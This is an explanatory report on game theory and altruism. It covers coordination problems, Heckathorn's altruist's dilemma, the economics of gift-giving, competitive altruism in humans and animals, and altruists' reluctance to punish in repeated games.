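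Anything that gives the players different roles breaks the symmetry. Random delay is often enough for people, who don't need to meet Dijkstra's standard. If two full altruists at a doorway try again after each failure, going or waiting with equal probability, the chance that they are still stuck after ten tries is less than one in a thousand. Or each could silently pick a whole number of seconds from 1 to 10 and go then if the other hasn't. They would pick the same number one time in ten, and the first to move would go after about four seconds on average. This works only if they pick at random, but a selfish person would be tempted to pick 1 every time and a self-effacing person to pick 10.

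Talking before acting has a similar weakness. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) analysed non-binding talk that doesn't itself affect payoffs, in a game with the same structure as the doorway. Both players announce at the same time what they mean to do. If the announcements are compatible, the players act on them. If not, they try again, and when the rounds run out, they guess. Applied to the doorway, the model gives these success rates.

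| Rounds of talk | Selfish players | Half-altruists (a = 1/2) | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| One | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| Three | 67% | 88% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 89% | 100% |

Selfish players can't coordinate in more than two thirds of cases, because each holds out for going first. Farrell shows that talk can't bring about complete coordination if players' interests conflict even slightly. Full altruists have no such conflict, so each round settles half of the remaining cases. People who count only the other's payoff get the same results as selfish players, because each holds out for going second. Kay's picture of Jim and Della arguing over who will make the sacrifice therefore fits people who care about each other more than themselves, but not people who care about both equally.

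*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested whether talking helps players coordinate in a game of this type. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that players succeeded 41% of the time without talk, 55% after one round in which both sent messages, and 63% after several such rounds. Crawford judges these rates very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts. When only one player could send a message, the rate was 95%, and the pair almost always ended up at the sender's favourite outcome. These participants therefore don't seem self-effacing, and they coordinated best when one person decided.

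One-way talk also did better in a newer experiment. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), each player knew something about their own payoffs that the other didn't. Players told the truth about it roughly 80% of the time whether one or both of them spoke, but they earned more when only one did.

One-way talk works by giving the players different roles, so it has no such advantage when they want to do the same thing. Crawford reports that pairs in stag hunts almost never reached the better equilibrium without talk, but reached it 53% of the time when one player spoke and 90% when both did. Each hunter needs reassurance from the other, which takes a message from both. The same is probably true of the friends in the exam game, who each need to hear that the other will study.

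A signal from outside can replace talk. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players couldn't communicate but received a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. When it recommended one of three equally good and fair equilibria, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it recommended an unfair one, the rate was only 16%. At a doorway, any suggestion about who goes first favours one person, but a coin toss gives both an equal chance of being favoured. Full altruists would follow even a lopsided suggestion, since their combined payoff is the same whoever goes first.

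### Right of way

The remaining remedy is a fixed order, such as right of way. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, describes two drivers who reach a junction from opposite sides. If both pull out, they may crash, and if both hold back, they waste time and may miss their chance. Road signs, traffic police and the highway code deal with this by setting who goes first.

A crash is much worse than a bump in a doorway, so caution is more valuable. In this example, the payoffs are the same as in the doorway, except that each driver loses 10 in a crash. Without a rule, selfish drivers in the mixed equilibrium crash 2.4% of the time and get through smoothly 26% of the time. Full altruists crash 1.3% of the time but get through smoothly only 20% of the time. The altruists do slightly better, with an average combined payoff of 0.35 against 0.31, because fewer crashes make up for more waiting.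 When both drivers follow a rule, the combined payoff is 3 every time.

Such a rule is a convention, an arbitrary arrangement that people follow because they expect others to. Once it exists, every kind of driver has a reason to follow it. Selfish drivers don't want to crash, and even a driver who cares only about the other's payoff doesn't help by stopping if the other has stopped too. But the rule has to cover every case. "Give way to the car on your right" settles who goes first when two cars meet on crossing roads, but if four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has another on its right and nobody may go.

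A considerate driver can undo the convention by stopping to let someone else go first. The other driver, expecting them to go, waits too. With the payoffs above, a full altruist without right of way will pull out only if they are more than 88% sure that the other driver will stay put, so an unexplained stop usually produces a standoff. A wave can resolve the standoff because it is a one-way message. But even then, the courteous driver gives up 1 so that the other can gain 1. The total stays at 3, so for a full altruist the exchange isn't worth any delay. It becomes worthwhile if the other driver has more to gain, for example after being stuck at a side road for ten minutes. However, a driver in the next lane who hasn't seen the wave will still be relying on the ordinary rule.

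## The altruist's dilemma, when help costs more than it gives

The courteous driver gives up 1 so that someone else can gain 1. Many favours take more from the helper than they give the recipient, such as spending an hour on a job the other person could have done in half the time. Suppose each of two people can give up 3 so that the other gains 2.

| | Column helps | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
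| Row helps | −1, −1 | −3, 2 |
| Row refuses | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each player would like to receive help, but both are better off if neither helps than if both do. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, T = 2, P = 0, R = −1 and S = −3, so T > P > R > S, which is the prisoner's dilemma order with the middle two payoffs swapped. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced this game in 1991 and called it the altruist's dilemma. Refusing is the dominant strategy for selfish players, and total welfare is highest when both refuse.

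### How one dilemma turns into the other

If the help were worth 4 instead of 2, mutual help would give each player 1, and the game would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) places both games in a larger family by varying how much a shared good is worth and how much of it a partial effort produces. In the simplified two-person version below, contributing always costs 3, and each person gets 0 if neither contributes.

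| Value to each if both contribute | Share of that value if only one does | Both contribute | Contribute alone | Let the other contribute | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Assurance game (a stag hunt) |
| 4 | 7/8 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Chicken |
| 8 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Privileged game (contributing is dominant) |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | Altruist's dilemma |

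An altruist's dilemma arises whenever a contribution costs more than the good is worth to each person, no matter how much of the good one person can produce alone. Any prisoner's dilemma of this kind therefore becomes an altruist's dilemma if costs rise or benefits fall far enough. Heckathorn concludes that altruist's dilemmas are as common in real life as prisoner's dilemmas.

That conclusion goes further than the argument, which shows that the two games are adjacent but not that people meet them equally often. People may well drop a joint project once it stops being worthwhile. A better reason to expect altruist's dilemmas is that extra help usually achieves less and less. Suppose ten neighbours can each patrol their street for one evening, at a cost of 3. The first patrol is worth 10 to the street as a whole, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. A selfish neighbour would get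 at most a tenth of the benefit of their patrol, so they stay at home. The net gain is highest, at 28, with seven or eight patrols, because the ninth and tenth cost more than they give. If everyone patrols out of duty, the net gain is still 25, compared with zero if nobody does.

### Who falls into the trap

According to Heckathorn, altruists cooperate in this game because the other player prefers that they do. His altruists are what this report calls self-effacing players, who count only the other's payoff. Their utilities are the payoffs in the first table with the two numbers in each cell swapped.

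| | Column helps | Column refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Row helps | −1, −1 | 2, −3 |
| Row refuses | −3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Helping is now dominant. If Column helps, Row gets −1 from helping and −3 from refusing, and if Column refuses, Row gets 2 from helping and 0 from refusing. Both therefore help and get −1, when they could have had 0 by both refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with "help" in place of "defect". As in the original, the players fail by their own standards, since each wanted the other to do well but left the other worse off.

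When both players help, neither could raise the other's payoff by choosing differently. Game theorists call this a Berge equilibrium. *Mutual support in games* gives the example of spouses who each choose the other's favourite kind of music. The result is good for the spouses, but in the altruist's dilemma the Berge equilibrium is the outcome that both players should avoid.

Most altruists do not face this dilemma. Helping changes Row's utility by 2*a* − 3 whatever Column does, so Row helps only if the altruism weight *a* is above 3/2. In general, the weight has to exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. That ratio is above 1 whenever the help is wasteful, so partial and full altruists, whose weights are at most 1, both refuse.

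Their escape depends on help being worth the same whether or not the recipient also helps. Heckathorn's shared goods don't always have this property. Suppose two people can each build half a bridge at a cost of 3. The whole bridge is worth 2 to each of them, and half a bridge is worth only 1/4 to each. If Row expects Column to build one half, building the other half adds 1.75 to each player's payoff, or 3.5 in total, for a cost of 3. A full altruist will build it, and so will a partial altruist with a weight above 5/7. If both build, each loses 1, so both would have been better off building nothing. If each expects the other not to build, neither builds. These players therefore have both a good and a bad equilibrium, as in the exam game, whereas self-effacing players in the original helping game have only the bad one.

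A fixed rule can have the same effect as self-effacing preferences. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, describes two friends who could each buy the other an $80 bottle of scotch that the recipient values at only $60. Full altruists wouldn't buy it, because the gift costs more than it is worth to the recipient. But people who follow the Golden Rule by doing whatever they would like the other to do (one of several readings of the rule) will both buy a bottle, since each would like to receive one, and each will end up $20 worse off.

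In another of Bergstrom's examples, a coin toss gives one neighbour $100 and the other $20, and both can then give money away. If an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, a full altruist who wins will hand over $40, which leaves each neighbour with $60. Neighbours who count only each other's payoff both hand over everything, so they swap prizes and the inequality is as large as before.

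Bergstrom thinks people rarely live up to such demanding rules, even when they say they believe in them. But people can fall into an altruist's dilemma at Christmas without being self-effacing all year.

### Unwanted gifts

Even full altruists can waste money if they misjudge how much the other values a gift, and the more people care about each other, the smaller the mistake it takes. If two full altruists each believe that the other values the scotch at $90, both will buy it, and each will lose $20 if the true figure is $60. A player with a weight of 1/2 would buy it only if they believed it was worth more than $160 to the friend.

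Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, tried to measure how much value holiday presents lose because givers, rather than recipients, choose them. In one survey, 86 Yale students estimated that all their presents together had cost an average of $438, and said they would have paid $313 for them. In a second survey, 58 students named the amount of cash that would have been as good as each present. This method usually produces higher valuations, and the gap was smaller, with presents that cost an estimated $509 valued at $462. Waldfogel concluded that giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of presents.

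The losses depended on who gave the present. On average, students in the second survey valued non-cash presents from friends at 99% of their price and those from grandparents at 63%. The samples were small (31 and 15 presents), but the difference is in the direction you'd expect if mistakes about taste caused the losses. Grandparents gave cash or gift certificates 42% of the time, compared with 12% for all givers, perhaps because many of them knew they were bad at guessing.

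Other economists reached the opposite conclusion. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, summarises two of the replies. Solnick and Hemenway used a larger sample and a different method, and more than half of their respondents valued a gift above its retail price. List and Shogren objected that both earlier estimates relied on hypothetical valuations. Using another method, they found that gift-giving raised welfare.

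Even if Waldfogel's figures are right, they don't show that the students and their families were in an altruist's dilemma. The students had to leave out sentimental value, which is part of what a present gives. The figures also compare presents with cash rather than with no present at all. A scarf that cost a well-off grandparent $50 and is worth $32 to a poor student may still do more good than harm, although $50 in cash would have done more good. The dilemma better describes two people in similar circumstances who exchange presents and would both prefer to stop.

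People may also give because they enjoy it. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, mentions a 1988 model by Palfrey and Rosenthal in which altruism is a fixed bonus for doing the right thing. In the helping game, a bonus above 3 makes someone help even if the help is worth nothing to the other player. Whether mutual help is then a failure depends on whether the bonus counts as a payoff. If it is 4 and does count, each player gets 3 from mutual help and 0 from mutual refusal, so both are better off helping. Even when the giver's enjoyment counts, Waldfogel points out, there is still waste if the giver could have spent the same amount on something equally enjoyable to give that the recipient would have valued more.

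### Romeo, Juliet and the spaghetti

So far, players have cared about each other's material payoffs. People in love also care about each other's happiness, which depends partly on their own. Bergstrom turned this into a puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989). Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and each can see how happy the other is from an "abdominal hedonimeter".

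In the simplest version, let r be the weight that Romeo puts on Juliet's happiness and j the weight that she puts on his:

Romeo's happiness = his spaghetti + r × Juliet's happiness

Juliet's happiness = her spaghetti + j × Romeo's happiness

Putting the second equation into the first gives

Romeo's happiness = (his spaghetti + r × her spaghetti) / (1 − rj)

If r = j = 1/2 and Romeo has a plate of 6 and Juliet a plate of 4, his happiness is 8 ÷ 3/4, or about 10.7, and hers is about 9.3. Povey found that the feedback only multiplies everything (here by 4/3), so Romeo behaves like someone with an altruism weight of r.

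This stops working when rj, the product of the weights Romeo and Juliet put on each other's happiness, reaches 1. If r = j = 1 and each has one unit of spaghetti, Romeo must be 1 happier than Juliet and Juliet 1 happier than Romeo, which is impossible. There would be no contradiction if each valued the other's spaghetti, rather than the other's happiness, as much as their own. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) credits the spaghetti example to the economist David Pearce.

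Above 1, the equations have a solution again, but with r = j = 2 and one unit of spaghetti each, both lovers have a happiness of −1. Ray and Vohra call this absurd, because it implies that both would be happier with less of the spaghetti they enjoy. Jamison instead traces the feedback step by step. Each lover's happiness starts at 1, rises to 3 in response to the other's, then to 7, then to 15, and keeps rising without limit.

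It also changes what they quarrel about. Suppose they have to finish a pot of 10 between them. By the formula, each unit Romeo eats lowers his happiness by 1/3, and each unit Juliet eats lowers it by 2/3. He therefore insists on taking the larger share to spare her, and she does the same to spare him. If you reject the negative solution and let each value the other's spaghetti twice as much as their own, each insists that the other take the larger share. In both cases, each wants the other to have the better part, like Kay's Jim and Della, who argue over who will make the sacrifice.

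These limits restrict when the altruist's dilemma can occur. If helping has a cost of 3 and a benefit of 2, both players will help only if r and j are both above 3/2, which makes their product more than 9/4. So love of each other's happiness can't lead both people to help at a loss unless it is so strong that the equations no longer make sense. It can lead one of them to do so, though. If r is 1.6 and j is 1/2, the product is only 0.8, and Romeo helps at a loss while Juliet doesn't help.

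Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, extends the analysis to larger groups, where weaker altruism is enough to cause runaway feedback. In a family of five who all put the same weight on each other's happiness, the feedback grows without limit once that weight reaches 1/4. Below that point, the family is more altruistic than the weight suggests, because each member also cares about the others indirectly, through everyone else's happiness. A weight of 1/5 on each person's happiness is equivalent to a weight of 1/2 on each person's material payoff. As the weight on happiness approaches 1/4, the weight on payoffs approaches 1, so evenly shared affection can bring members arbitrarily close to valuing each other's payoffs as much as their own, but not more.

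Surprisingly, Ray and Vohra prove that when people affect each other *only* through their happiness, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone happier without making someone else less happy. In this setting, Romeo's choices matter to Juliet only to the extent that they make him happier or sadder. The result also requires that the feedback between them settles on a single answer and that a few technical conditions hold. It rules out bad equilibria like the one in the exam game. Each lover has already chosen the best dinner given how happy the other is, so neither can become happier unless the other does first, and feedback that dies away can't make them both happier by itself.

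The theorem doesn't apply to the two students, because studying directly lowers an idle friend's payoff, whatever mood the studious one is in. It doesn't cover the helping game for the same reason. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that the games it does cover are widespread. But the theorem shows that, in a stable system, caring about each other's happiness creates bad equilibria only if people's choices also affect each other in some other way.

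### Norms that demand too much help

Selfish people can end up in the altruist's dilemma too. Heckathorn's explanation is that people can often influence what others do, and in this game everyone gains when somebody else helps. Suppose each player can pressure the other into helping at a cost of 0.5. If only Row does this, Row gets 1.5 and Column gets −3. If both do, each gets −1.5. Applying pressure is better for each player whatever the other does, so two selfish people push each other into helping and do even worse than two self-effacing ones. If the help were worth 4, the same pressure would leave each with 0.5, rather than the 0 they would get without it.

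How much a norm benefits a group depends on which dilemma the group is in, and a norm that began in a prisoner's dilemma can outlast it. For example, neighbours who learned to disapprove of anyone who skipped a patrol may keep disapproving after the burglaries have stopped.

Heckathorn calls pressure to contribute "compliant control" and pressure against contributing "oppositional control". How much a group cooperates depends on the balance between them, which depends on who has power. People who resist a norm of helping look like free riders, and they do the same damage in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an altruist's dilemma they protect the group from wasting its effort.

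Resistance can also arise when contributing is worthwhile. In the computer simulations of *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006), rewards for contributing sometimes led groups to discourage it. Whether this happened depended on the size of the rewards, how much people had to compete for them, and how strongly members influenced each other. When workers compete for a single bonus, for example, each gains if colleagues slow down. A companion paper, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, reports that group cohesion, which usually supports collective effort, can have the opposite effect in these conditions. Close-knit groups are good at enforcing their norms, including norms against contributing.

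Heckathorn's example of an altruist's dilemma comes from his own extended family, where senior relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for each other. An adult who stopped giving alone might have seemed mean. Instead, the family put everyone's name in a hat, and each adult bought a present only for the person they drew. In a family of ten adults, that would cut the number of presents from 90 to 10. If each present lost $20 of its value, as the scotch did, the family would save $1,600 a year.

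## Competing to be the most generous

In Heckathorn's family, an adult who stopped buying presents risked seeming mean, but could avoid this by giving about as much as everyone else. If people admire only whoever gives the most, though, givers who want admiration have to compete to outgive each other.

Competitive generosity means giving in order to be seen to give more than others. It starts when people can see who gives what, and they offer the most generous something that not every giver can have, such as a marriage, a business partnership or a place of honour. Each giver then has to beat the others, who know this and raise their own gifts. Because the gifts are limited by how much the givers want the prize, they can grow far beyond what the recipients need. For example, someone who hopes to impress the boss has a reason to buy a departing colleague a fourth bottle of champagne, even though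 the colleague may have no use for it.

The biologist Gilbert Roberts named this "competitive altruism" in 1998. According to *Biological trade and markets*, a review of research on how animals choose partners, the idea is that people compete to be known as the best Samaritan on the block, not just a good one. Older theories explained kindness to strangers by repayment, which leaves open why anyone would repay. Partner choice avoids this problem. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that choosers don't need to give anything up to reward a helper, because a partnership that benefits both sides can be reward enough.

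### Two givers and one prize

Suppose Ann and Bob both want the same seat on a charity's board, and the seat is worth V to each of them. It goes to whoever gives more, and neither gets their gift back. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

Let V be 10. If Ann knew that Bob would give 4, she would give slightly more and win. Bob would then want to give slightly more than that, and so on up to 10, where the loser would do better to give nothing. But then the winner could win with almost nothing, and the bidding would start again. So no fixed pair of gifts is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each picks a gift at random, with every amount from 0 to 10 equally likely. If Bob does this, a gift of 3 gives Ann a 30% chance of a prize worth 10. That chance is worth 3, the same as her gift, and the same is true of any other amount up to 10.

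Each therefore gives 5 on average, and the expected gifts add up to 10, the full value of the seat. Ann and Bob gain nothing from the contest on average, and half the time they give away more between them than the seat is worth. Extra rivals don't change the expected total, so if ten people compete, each gives an average of 1.

Whether the contest does any good depends on b, the value recipients get from each unit given. Someone would have got the seat anyway, so the contest changes total welfare by (b − 1)V on average, which is a loss when b is below 1 and a gain when it is above 1.

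Altruism can make the result better or worse, depending on whom the givers care about. Givers who value the recipients' gains lose less by giving, so they give more. If they also care about their rival, winning matters less to them, and they give less. The table shows both effects for a prize of 10 and an altruism weight of 1/2.

| Whom the givers care about | Expected gifts if b = 1/2 | Change in total welfare | Expected gifts if b = 3/2 | Change in total welfare |
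|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 10 | −5 | 10 | +5 |
| The recipients too | 13.3 | −6.7 | 40 | +20 |
| The recipients and each other | 6.7 | −3.3 | 20 | +10 |

When gifts are wasteful, people who care about the recipients but not about their rivals do more damage than selfish people. Full altruists, who care about their rivals too, wouldn't hold a wasteful contest because they don't mind who wins.

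### Telling rivalry from concern

A gift looks the same whether the giver wants to help the recipient or to beat a rival, and many givers want both. Rivals have reason to hide their motive, because onlookers want to find people who care. Onlookers seem to know this. In *Maimonides' Ladder*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found that people judged a gift less charitable when the recipient knew who had given it.

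One way to separate the motives is to look at giving without an audience. In the GoFundMe data analysed in *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations*, 21% of donations were anonymous, so a good deal of giving doesn't seek public credit. Another way is to watch how people respond when somebody else gives a lot. Someone who cares only about the recipient should be pleased and may give less, because the need is now smaller. Someone competing to be the most generous has to give more, but people who take the large gift as a sign of what is expected also give more, so a good test has to rule out imitation.

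Competitive and kind motives for giving may also belong to different people. Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, surveyed 103 women and found that those who reported more competitive altruism scored higher on Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and lower on agreeableness. The sample was small and the questionnaire was new, but the result is the opposite of what you'd expect if competitive givers were simply very kind.

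### Donors and experiments

Raihani and Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, studied how donors respond to large gifts on 2,561 fundraising pages for the 2014 London Marathon. Each page showed a photo of the runner and a list of donations, usually with names. Raihani and Smith looked for donations of more than £50 that were at least twice the page's average so far, and could tell the donor's sex from the name in 668 cases. Men who donated after one of these usually gave £9.61 more than earlier men on the same page. But if the large donor was a man and the runner was a woman whom independent raters had placed in the most attractive quarter, men gave a further £28.35. The average donation on these pages was only about £30. Women showed no similar response to attractive male runners.

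Imitation doesn't explain this well, because men responded much less when the large donor was a woman or the runner was a man. Concern for the charity doesn't either. Raihani and Smith add that the men may not have known they were competing.

It is less clear that the men gained anything. Barclay (2005) found that women considered altruistic men more desirable than neutral ones for long-term relationships. But *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* describes an experiment in rural Senegal in which men gave more to charity when young women were watching. Their generosity made no difference to how attractive the observers found them, so people may sometimes compete to be generous without getting the benefit they are competing for.

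In a laboratory experiment, Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans*, varied whether generosity could win someone a partner. Pairs of people could each give up to $10, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In the first version, chance decided which one, and the newcomer knew nothing about the earlier gifts. In the second, chance still decided, but the newcomer knew what each had given. In the third, the newcomer knew and could choose. People gave more only when the newcomer could choose, so being observed was not enough to increase giving. Because the experimenters doubled the gifts, this competition raised total welfare.

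*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) failed to replicate the result in an online experiment with 2,253 people. Some participants had 50 cents and could spend up to 45 of them to help someone who had received an unfair share of money. Others could pay to punish the person responsible. Across both groups, participants spent about 5 cents more if a future partner would see their choice than if nobody would. The increase was about 8 cents if the partner could also choose between them and a rival, but the extra 3 cents could easily be due to chance.

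Generosity did win partners in the online experiment, where choosers picked the bigger helper 63 times out of 65. The two experiments may have had different results because their prizes differed. Winners in Barclay and Willer's experiment were sure of fresh money to play with, while winners in Batistoni and colleagues' experiment got only what their new partner chose to entrust to them. On average that left them with about 36 cents, but nobody could know this in advance.

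Some people compete to come first even when there is no prize. In *Does competition affect giving?*, Duffy and Kornienko (2010) gave 60 students $10 in each of ten rounds to divide with an anonymous person in another room. The students sat in groups of five, and after each round the experimenter ranked them on a blackboard by code letter, so nobody knew who had come first. Students gave an average of $2.59 in groups ranked by how much they gave, $1.37 in groups ranked at random and $0.74 in groups ranked by how much they kept. The difference between the first two averages is only marginally significant, and giving fell in the later rounds in the groups ranked by how much they gave, perhaps because coming first was expensive. Rank alone seems to be a weak incentive, and the wish to come first made people give less when they were ranked by how much they kept.

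Rivalry can also raise offers where altruism is an unlikely motive. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) had two chimpanzees offer grapes to a third, who could accept only one offer. A chimpanzee's last offer in a session had a 57% chance of being higher than its first with a rival, and a 37% chance without one. Average offers were no higher with a rival, though, because the bidding started lower. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern could be ordinary bargaining.

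### The potlatch

The potlatch is a ceremony of the Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, including the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia. The host gives property to assembled guests, traditionally in order of rank. In older accounts, hosts could expect repayment with interest, so giving left them poorer only for a time, but rivalry drove some of them to destroy their own belongings. Giving and destroying differ greatly in b. A blanket that changes hands is about as useful to its new owner as to the old one, so b is close to 1, whereas b is 0 for a blanket that is burnt.

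Angelbeck argues that descriptions of the potlatch as investment or "warfare through gifting" are based on a narrow period, when the fur trade and colonial capitalism had already changed life on the coast. Northwest Coast peoples themselves describe it as a way to celebrate, witness public business and build a community. Trade could have inflated the gifts, because in the contest above, rivals for the same rank give away twice as many blankets if traders halve the cost of each one.

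Canada banned the potlatch in 1885, and police arrested guests at the Kwakwaka'wakw chief Dan Cranmer's potlatch in 1921. According to The Advocate (2021), a legal magazine, some hosts then took gifts from house to house, and public potlatches resumed after the ban ended in 1951. Hosts who risked prosecution to give without a crowd probably had purposes besides display. This does not rule out rivalry before colonisation, but the most destructive potlatches are poor evidence of the institution's usual purpose.

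### Babblers on guard

The biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that animals compete to help too. He saw helping as a handicap, a burden that proves the helper's quality because a weaker animal couldn't bear it. His main example was the Arabian babbler, a thrush-sized bird that lives in groups in the Israeli desert. While the others feed, one babbler often sits on a high perch and keeps watch.

Dattner, Zahavi and Zahavi (2016), in *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler*, report 637 hours of observations of 12 groups. The dominant male guarded most, and often took over from the second-ranking male, his rival for mating. Sometimes he fed the rival first, and occasionally he pushed or pecked him off the perch. About a third of all takeovers came within a minute of the previous guard's arrival, before that bird was likely to be tired or hungry. Even in the morning, when the birds guarded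 most, the perch was empty about two thirds of the time. A bird that wanted only to protect the group could have helped more by guarding when the perch was empty. In four groups, the second-ranking male drove out the dominant one and then guarded more than twice as much as before, so he had been able to guard more earlier.

The biologist Jonathan Wright and his colleagues had concluded in 2001 that body mass explained much of the variation in guarding and that there was little evidence of competition. On that view, well-fed birds guard because they have less need to keep eating. Dattner and the Zahavis reply that the link with weight comes from including young birds, which are light and guard little. In five of the seven groups where they knew the weights of the two top-ranking males, the second-ranking male was heavier but guarded less.

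A bird may also guard for its own safety. *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* (Ostreiher and Heifetz, 2017) reports on 38 babblers that lived alone in other groups' territory. All of them still kept watch, although they had no group to impress. They did so less than they had as group members, and the drop was sharper for birds that had been dominant. Zahavi's theory could explain the sharper drop, but so could a dominant bird's greater interest in spotting intruders that might want to breed. That interest doesn't as easily explain why a dominant male displaces a rival that has just started keeping watch.

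The case for competition is weaker for other kinds of help. Zahavi's group also reported that babblers interfere with each other when feeding chicks, but later observers saw no obvious interference and found that birds of every rank fed chicks at similar rates. *Helping as a signal and the effect of a potential audience* (2008) found no evidence that bell miners, another species with helpers at the nest, feed chicks to advertise their quality. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review, rejects Zahavi's idea as a general account of honest signals. Babblers could still compete over guarding even if Zahavi was wrong about chick feeding and about honest signals in general.

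### When a contest is worth its cost

Competing to be generous helps most when people would otherwise leave a shared good to others. Duffy and Kornienko cite laboratory and field studies in which auctions and lotteries for charity reduced free riding. But the competition can go too far. Suppose neighbours can each patrol their street at a cost of 3, and every extra patrol is worth less than the last. Selfish neighbours normally stay at home, but if they compete for a reputation worth 24, they will spend about 24 in total, enough for eight patrols, which gives the street its highest net gain. If the reputation is worth 60, they will spend about 60 on twenty patrols that are worth at most 55 to the street, so they would have been better off with no patrols.

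A contest can also show an onlooker who would make a good partner. In the experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, people who had spent more on helping later returned more of the money that a partner entrusted to them. This works when giving is easier for people who care about the recipients. Suppose Ann values the recipients' gains as much as her own, Bob doesn't value them at all, and b is 1/2. Giving a unit is then a net loss of 1/2 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Both want the prize of 10, and each knows the other's motives, but the onlooker doesn't. In equilibrium, Bob gives nothing half the time, and the onlooker picks Ann 75% of the time, instead of 50% without the contest. Together, Ann and Bob give 7.5 on average, and half of that is wasted, so the contest is worthwhile only if a caring partner is worth at least 15 more to the onlooker than an uncaring one.

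Giving is easier for rich people, so a large gift may reflect wealth rather than kindness. Onlookers can correct for this if they know what each giver could afford. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) found that people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. Onlookers who rely on hearsay also need it to be accurate. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports an experiment in which people cooperated more when others could select them, and cooperators passed on more honest gossip than defectors did.

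Even an accurate contest rewards only the help that people see. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models what happens when partners are easy to replace. People help more in public, to attract partners, but they have less reason to look after the partner they already have. In the model, partner choice does more good when relationships are short, when onlookers judge people by the help they see, and when people can have several partners at once. In a long friendship, where much of the help is private, the losses can be larger. Someone with plenty of other friends may bring the best present to your party but do little for you when nobody else would know.

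## Threats that altruists do not carry out, and help that is exploited

Two people who expect to deal with each other for years can keep each other honest even when no one else is watching, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. But the threat works only if the person making it would carry it out, and people who care about each other may not want to.

### How threats keep up cooperation

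In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 2, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose two selfish players repeat this game indefinitely and both follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Compared with continued cooperation, a player who defects gains 4 in that round and loses 4 in every later round.

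Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is close to 1 for patient players and close to 0 for impatient ones. (It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.) Cheating doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least

gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + loss in each later round)

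Here that is 4/(4 + 4), so selfish players can keep cooperating if their discount factor is at least 1/2.

Altruism makes cheating less tempting because the cheat cares about the person being hurt. If both players have an altruism weight of 1/4, the gain from cheating falls to 2.5 in utility and the later loss rises to 5, so a discount factor of 1/3 is enough to sustain cooperation. But altruism can weaken the punishment. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal.

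### Sharing bread and cheese

In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people each own a different good and decide how much of it to keep. In a version with simple numbers, one player gets a loaf of bread each day and the other gets a cheese. Each player's payoff is the square root of the product of the share they keep and the share they receive. If both give away half, each gets 0.5, the highest equal payoff possible. Without an agreement, selfish players keep everything and get 0.

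| | Selfish players | Altruism weight of 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share each keeps without an agreement | 100% | 90% |
| Material payoff without an agreement | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gain in utility from cheating once | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Loss of utility in each later round | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Discount factor needed | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The slight altruists share a little even after their agreement collapses. A little cheese makes a big difference to someone who has only bread, so the collapse is much less of a threat. Altruism reduces the temptation by a quarter but the punishment by more than half. The players therefore need a 40% higher discount factor, the same increase that Alger and Weibull report when they rework Bernheim and Stark's example.

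The damage is small, though. If the discount factor is 0.35, the altruists can't sustain an even split, but they can sustain an agreement in which each keeps 56%. That gives each 0.496 instead of 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.2, selfish players can't sustain an even split either, and without one they may get nothing, while altruists are sure of at least 0.3.

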